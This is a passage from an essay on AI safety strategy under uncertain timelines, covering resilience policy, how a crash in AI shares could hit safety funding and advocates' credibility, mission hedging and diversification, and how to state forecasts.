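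Ord wants the field as a whole to cover every plausible timeline while individuals specialise. Somebody with a senior job at an AI company is well placed to focus on the next two years, unlike a secondary-school student. This division of labour makes sense, but it works only if somebody checks whether everyone's work together covers the plausible timelines. Ord worries that the safety community may already be betting on early AI rather than just hedging against it, and admits that it is hard to see everything the community is working on.

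A funder can also keep options open by paying in stages. The theory group might get three years of funding, with renewal depending on its results and on how capability trends have changed. Lempert and colleagues warn that decision-makers can feign flexibility to delay hard choices. Writing down the conditions for renewal at the start makes this harder. Very frequent reviews would be self-defeating, because few good students will begin a ten-year programme that might close after a brief fall in AI share prices.

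### Resilience and the worst case

Narayanan and Kapoor have worked out the most detailed robust strategy for governments. They expect AI to spread gradually, like other important technologies, but want policies that would still help, or at least do no harm, if that forecast is wrong. They call their approach resilience, which means acting in advance so that society can limit the damage when something goes wrong.

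*AI as Normal Technology* recommends "no regret" measures, including funding research on AI risks, hiring technical experts into government, requiring developers to report serious incidents, protecting whistleblowers and building early warning systems. It's hard to think of a timeline on which these would be a mistake. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that the first paper's picture of AI is deeply wrong, but accepts that its policy conclusions may be correct, partly because defences must keep up with attackers.

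Derek Thompson argued that AI's dangers are unusual enough to justify extraordinary measures, such as stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor's reply, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, argues that restricting who can have powerful models gains little time, because openly available models are only months behind the best ones. It adds that if the restrictions fail and society has no other defences, the damage will be greater.

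"AI as Normal Technology" offers software security as a precedent for resilience. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find software flaws at a scale no human could match. Defenders used the same tools to fix their systems, and had better access to those systems than attackers did. Against biological attacks, governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, which would help whether or not the attacker had used AI. The paper acknowledges that the transition to new kinds of cyberattack was painful, that schools, hospitals and power grids are still poorly defended, and that resilience requires cooperation between many agencies, which the American government has not been good at.

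Resilience works best against people who misuse AI, since defenders can use AI too. It is much less reassuring if the danger is a system more capable than any human defender, which might arrive before basic defenses, such as updated hospital computers, are in place. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that some resilience measures, such as promoting competition and open models, would help if AI remains a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing such measures cautiously and being ready to change course, but that may not be possible once thousands of people have downloaded an open model, because nobody can recall it.

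A more general problem with looking for policies that everybody can accept is that it rules out measures that make sense only in the worst case, such as preparing to halt the training of the most powerful models. Some people will always reject these measures because they would be costly and pointless if the worst case never came. A government could therefore adopt every policy on the no-regret list and still have no way to stop a dangerous project in 2029.

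Regret can hide the fact that every option is bad, because it only compares the options on the list with each other. If every option would fail in 2029, they all have almost no regret there. If the three scores for 2029 in the funder's table were 1, 0.2 and 0 instead of 10, 2 and 0, that column would have almost no effect on the choice, although the situation it describes would be much worse. A planner should therefore look at the scores as well as the regrets and, where every score is low, look for a new option, even one that would be useless on other timelines.

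Ord compares the problem to a town near a volcano, where some experts expect an eruption within a year and others in ten years or more. Earthworks to divert the lava would take too long to help if the eruption came within a year. An evacuation plan would save the people in either case, but not the buildings. The mayor should start both despite these limits. The equivalent for AI is to fund broad resilience and long-term research while preparing a few emergency measures that governments and companies may never need, such as tested procedures for halting a training run.

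## Protecting safety funding and credibility from a crash

A crash could badly damage AI safety work even if it barely slowed AI development. Much of the field's money comes from people who got rich from technology shares, increasingly AI shares. Much of its political influence comes from having correctly predicted that AI would advance quickly. If AI shares collapsed while AI kept improving, safety groups could lose money and influence when they most needed them.

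### Who pays for safety work

Coefficient Giving is by far the biggest funder of AI safety, according to *AI safety funder bulletin*. Most of the money it has given away came from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* puts its giving for 2026 at $2 billion across all causes. The couple also invested early in Anthropic. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that they moved that stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. This reduces a conflict of interest, but the stake can still lose its value.

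Grants tend to follow asset prices. GiveWell, which recommends health charities, attributes Coefficient Giving's renewed commitment of $175 million for 2026 partly to growth in the assets of Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Presumably grants also shrink when asset prices fall.

Coefficient has been looking for other donors. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* says that it directed over $200 million from them that year, more than double the previous total. But new donors offer little protection if they own the same shares, and many of the richest new donors will be Anthropic's founders and staff. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, describes three sources of Anthropic money. The table values them at $87.64 a share, the closing price on 23 November:

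| Source | Value | When the money can move |
|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund, which holds 5% of the company | $74 billion | No timetable yet |
| Shares pledged by staff, plus the company's matching gifts | about $70 billion | Most holders must wait up to 180 days after the listing |
| The seven co-founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | about $118 billion | Up to a year after the listing; not legally binding |

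The first two had been worth $156 billion two trading days earlier, when the shares traded at about $95. The $12 billion drop was six times what Coefficient expects to give away in all of 2026.

Anthropic employees say they will give away billions, but nobody knows how much will go to AI safety. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* predicts that safety testing and alignment research will be well funded and that groups that want to halt AI development will get very little. METR protects its independence by refusing money from AI companies and their executives, but it could still lose funding in a crash if its other donors own AI shares.

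Safety teams inside AI companies are more directly exposed to a crash, because companies can cut research budgets at short notice. They aren't secure in good times either. Well before the sell-off, OpenAI closed its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI more capable than people.

Comparing an AI crash to the 2022 collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX overstates the risk to charities. Some charities had to return FTX grants because the money came from fraud. According to Transformer, Jeff Kaufman, who works at the biosecurity group SecureBio, argued that nobody would claw back donations of legitimately earned Anthropic shares. A charity that had already sold its shares would keep the money if their value later fell.

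### A five-year plan when AI shares halve

A hypothetical funder has $100 million, including $60 million in AI shares, and plans to give away $20 million a year for five years. Just before the first payment, its AI shares lose half their value.

What happens next depends on the other $40 million. If that is in ordinary shares, it will probably fall too. Say it falls by 20%, to $32 million. The funder then has $62 million, or $12.4 million a year. If instead the $40 million is in cash and short-term government bonds, the funder has a reserve that covers two full years of grants. This table ignores interest and ordinary investment returns:

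| | Grants in each of years 1–2 | Grants in each of years 3–5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No crash | $20m | $20m | $100m |
| No reserve, prices stay low | $12.4m | $12.4m | $62m |
| No reserve, prices recover by year 3 | $12.4m | $20m | $85m |
| Reserve, prices stay low | $20m | $10m | $70m |
| Reserve, prices recover by year 3 | $20m | $20m | $100m |

The reserve is most valuable if prices recover, because the funder never has to sell when they are lowest. If prices don't recover, the reserve only postpones most of the cut, which is severe when it comes in year 3. Even so, two years is enough time for a grantee to look for other donors, or for the doctoral students on the ten-year theory project to finish what they have started.

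Funders should expect to face a crash in AI shares. In *AI stocks could crash*, Todd (2024) used option prices to estimate that Nvidia's share price had about a 15% chance of falling by more than half in any one year. If each year were independent, the chance of this happening at least once during a five-year plan would be about 56%. A broad basket of AI shares is less volatile than Nvidia, but funders should still plan for it to halve.

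### Mission hedging

Some donors hold AI shares on purpose. *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (Roth Tran, 2017) showed why a charity might want to own shares in companies it opposes, a strategy called mission hedging. For example, a foundation that fights lung cancer could buy tobacco shares. Their value should rise and fall with smoking, so the foundation would have more money when there is more cancer to prevent and less when there is less to do.

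In Roth Tran's model, moving a dollar from asset k to asset j changes the expected good by

Cov(m, rⱼ − rₖ) + E[m] × E[rⱼ − rₖ]

where r is an asset's return and m is how much good an extra dollar does. The second term is ordinary investing: choose whatever has the higher expected return. The first is the hedge. It is positive if asset j beats asset k in the futures where money is most useful, so a foundation may sensibly accept a lower return.

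Hillebrandt (2018), in *A generalized strategy of ‘mission hedging’*, gives an example of investing $1 million when two futures are equally likely. An ordinary portfolio earns $50,000 either way. Fossil fuel shares earn $10,000 if global warming is mild and $60,000 if it is severe. A climate charity can buy 10 years of healthy life per $1,000 in the mild future and 100 in the severe one. The fossil fuel shares earn less on average, $35,000, but pay for an average of 3,050 healthy years, compared with 2,750 for the ordinary portfolio.

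Hillebrandt suggested that people worried about AI could do the same with technology shares. This would work only if AI shares rise as the danger approaches and extra money does more good then, and both conditions are doubtful.

In the seven weeks to 20 November, Nvidia lost almost half its value while AI systems were settling famous open problems. To see how much a failure of this kind matters, suppose fast and slow AI progress are equally likely, and a dollar does twice as much good if progress is fast. AI shares double in one future and halve in the other:

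| One dollar in | Worth if progress is fast | Worth if progress is slow | Expected good |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI shares, if the hedge works | $2.00 | $0.50 | 2.25 |
| A safe asset with the same average return | $1.25 | $1.25 | 1.88 |
| AI shares, if they fall as AI improves | $0.50 | $2.00 | 1.50 |

A hedge that works does 20% more good than the safe asset, and one that runs backwards does 20% less.

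Seven weeks is a short test of something donors would hold for years, and AI shares and AI capability have both risen a great deal since 2023. But longer records aren't encouraging either. *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn’t Mission-Hedge AI Progress* found a correlation of only 0.21 between revenue growth and share returns in US industries from 1973 to 2013, which fell to 0.04 after subtracting the overall market. Semiconductor shares had a correlation of 0.17 with scores on AI benchmarks, barely higher than the S&P 500's 0.15. The post estimated that a simple basket of AI shares would have a correlation of at most 0.3 with AI progress. Its data end before ChatGPT, when AI was a small part of most of these companies' business, so the link may be stronger now.

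Listed AI shares are also an incomplete hedge because, as Chen points out, much of the wealth from a sudden leap in AI would go to founders, early investors and companies that don't exist yet, and the public can't buy those stakes.

The other requirement, that money does more good when AI is close, may also be wrong. If Forethought is right that tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend well in a year or two, m is lower when progress is fastest, and the hedge provides more money when each dollar does less good. Other donors' wealth also lowers m during a boom, because it rises with AI valuations. Lewars (2026), in *Most donors get risk wrong*, warns that if those valuations crash, most of the effective altruism movement's funding will crash at the same time, and that a charitable dollar will be worth the most then. A donor with the same investments as the others would have the least to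 give at that point.

Todd has a better argument for holding AI shares. If transformative AI arrives, AI companies could grow from about 5% of the stock market to more than half, so their shares might beat the market tenfold. But this argument is mostly about expected returns, the second term in Roth Tran's formula, and it assumes that donors could still sell the shares and spend the money in time. Commenters on Todd's post objected that AI shares give safety donors a financial reason to oppose a pause in AI development. Putting the shares in a charitable fund removes the personal profit, but the prospect of giving away a billion dollars may still sway the donor.

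Roth Tran called mission hedging "a specific strategy for specific foundations" in an interview with the American Economic Association (2019). It probably doesn't suit AI safety funders, since so many already hold more AI shares than they would choose to buy.

### Selling early and making promises

Diversification is the obvious alternative, and it has a price. Take the same $100 million and assume the rest of the portfolio doesn't change:

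| Share of assets in AI | AI shares halve | AI shares double |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (a strong mission hedge) | $55m | $190m |
| 60% | $70m | $160m |
| 20% | $90m | $120m |

If returns to safety spending are logarithmic, as in the earlier budget example, and AI shares are equally likely to double or halve, the best proportion of funds to hold in them is 50%. This falls to 20% if the chance of doubling is 40%, and to zero if it is one in three. Because a modest change in optimism about AI shares changes the answer so much, a funder should not trust its own optimism too much. The calculation should cover all the money in the field, so if other donors hold more than the ideal proportion, a new donor should usually hold less.

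Anthropic's staff have mostly held their shares. When they had a chance to sell in April, buyers could not get as many shares as they wanted. Lewars notes that holding paid off handsomely, but also cites a study of about 26,000 American shares since 1926, in which most did worse than one-month government bills and 4% of companies accounted for the market's entire net gain.

Selling shares early is the most reliable protection for people who can do it. Most of Anthropic's staff can't sell much before spring, so they would be fully exposed to a crash this winter. They can set a schedule of sales now and stick to it, which is easier than deciding each month whether the price will go higher. They should put at least some of the proceeds into cash or government bonds because, as Todd notes, other shares and cryptocurrency would probably fall at the same time.

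A multi-year grant moves risk from the grantee to the funder, who can usually bear it better, though it doesn't reduce the total risk. This works only if the funder promises dollars and holds enough safe assets to cover them. If the funder promises shares instead, the charity keeps all of the risk. Lewars suggests that donors work out how much they can securely commit over two years, and thinks that one cheque with no follow-up is often worse than none.

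### How a slump could discredit safety advocates

Safety funding is easier to protect from a crash than credibility. Leicht argues in *Bubble Politics* that AI policy is more exposed to a crash than AI itself. People who advise governments on advanced AI have earned their standing by predicting that AI would advance faster than expected. If "the AI bubble" bursts, many politicians will think they were wrong.

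Leicht argues that this could happen even if they were right, because investors have put money into AI bets that cannot all pay off. For example, investors have bet both that a few countries will run AI services for the whole world and that every country will need its own data centres. When one bet fails, nervous investors may sell the others as well. Politicians then find it embarrassing to support AI projects, which gives investors another reason to sell.

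Leicht expects a crash to have four consequences. Experts who took AI seriously would lose credibility, as would policies that favour the industry, such as faster permits for data centres. Proposals to prevent catastrophes would suffer because they rest on the idea that AI will become extremely powerful. Populist campaigns against AI would gain ground, since serious experts were one of the few checks on them.

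Todd similarly worries that safety advocates could look like alarmists who "fell for another 'bubble'", and that new policies could be harder to pass for years. Funding cuts would hurt morale, leading to infighting, then bad press and even lower morale. Missed forecast dates would make all this worse. AI 2027 will look refuted on 1 January 2028, even though its makers' own regrading pointed to later dates.

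Todd and Leicht disagree about what to do. Todd recommends going on record that a crash is possible and not hyping short-term capabilities. Leicht thinks it is too late for this, because sceptics will quote any new caveat as proof that the believers are losing faith. He advises people who made bold claims to keep quiet for a while if a crash comes, since "I only said the technical trend would continue" sounds like an excuse even if it is true.

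Leicht is right about excuses made after a crash. But silence is poor advice for the field as a whole, because somebody has to answer when a minister asks whether the danger has passed. People who wrote beforehand that prices might collapse without AI slowing down are best placed to answer. This was easy to say in 2024, and it is still easier to say now than it will be after the next crash.

*We're not prepared for an AI market crash* argues the opposite, that a crash is the best opportunity to restrict AI companies. It predicts that journalists will turn on them and the public will be angry about the waste. But it also predicts that during a slump people will ridicule talk of powerful AI. It therefore recommends a broad coalition of groups with other complaints, and possibly civil disobedience, for which it suggests AI safety people lack the training and temperament.

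Both sides broadly expect warnings about very powerful AI to lose their audience while popular hostility to AI companies grows. Leicht sees that hostility as a threat to sensible policy, while the post proposes using it.

### The politics of autumn 2026

The sell-off partly tests these forecasts. Falling share prices didn't make politicians lose interest in restricting the industry. Besides the midterm votes for data-centre moratoriums, Bomey reports that both parties were scrutinising exports of AI chips.

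This fits the idea of a window for regulation and Leicht's forecast of populism equally well. A moratorium on data centres may slow AI down, but it doesn't require anybody to test a model or report an accident. It is also hard to attribute the result to the sell-off, because prices had been falling for only a month when people voted, and the vote then gave investors another reason to worry.

A campaign that counted on AI companies being too poor to lobby would have been badly mistaken. Anthropic raised more than $80 billion in the middle of the slump. Canelakes reports that it also gave $40 million during the year to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards.

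The worst case for credibility would be a crash in share prices when AI itself also seems disappointing, and that hasn't happened. It is hard to persuade people that AI was all hype while it is solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. This autumn is therefore not evidence that advocates' reputations would survive a slump in which the new models were unimpressive.

### Stating timelines

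Some ways of stating a timeline almost invite a slump to refute it. Here is an invented example of a poor one:

> Superintelligence is coming by 2028. The smartest investors in the world are betting trillions on it, so Congress must act now.

An argument for an AI safety law is vulnerable to a crash if it uses share prices as evidence, because a fall in prices then becomes evidence against it. It is also vulnerable if it forecasts a single date, such as 2028, without a probability, and makes the case for the law depend on that date. If 2028 passes without the predicted development, the law looks unnecessary too.

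A better version uses the planner's illustrative numbers from earlier:

Companies should report serious AI accidents whether transformative AI comes in five years or twenty. We think there is a 50% chance that it comes by the end of 2031 and a 20% chance that it comes after 2040. AI shares may well crash before then, but that would lower our 50% estimate only slightly. If several companies' models stopped improving for nine months, we would lower it to about 17%.

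The recommendation comes first because it is what a busy official is most likely to remember. The forecast allows for a crash and names something that would change the advocates' minds. They would also need to define "transformative AI" so that other people could check whether it had arrived. They would still be open to criticism, as they should be. If they give twenty events a 50% chance each and only three happen, people ought to trust them less.

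A careful statement is also less exciting, and Leicht may be right that the nuance won't reach the public. But policymakers keep old memos, and an advocate can at least write memos that will still be accurate later.

### What to settle before a crash

Some steps are much easier to take while prices are high. A funder can schedule its share sales and move the money for two years of promised grants into safe assets. Charities can ask their donors what they own, since relying on five donors who hold the same shares is not much safer than relying on one. Advocates can draft the laws they want and get to know groups outside AI safety. After a crash, they might have only a few months of public attention, which is too short to do either from scratch.

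Other commitments should wait. A charity shouldn't sign a long lease or double its staff because of a revocable pledge of shares that donors can't yet sell. Funders should also keep some cash uncommitted for a crash, when computing power would probably become cheap and good researchers might be looking for work.

If the funder pays for the ten-year theory project in stages, it could promise the first three years of salaries in dollars and hold bonds to cover them. The students would then know that a fall in Nvidia's share price couldn't end their work during those years.
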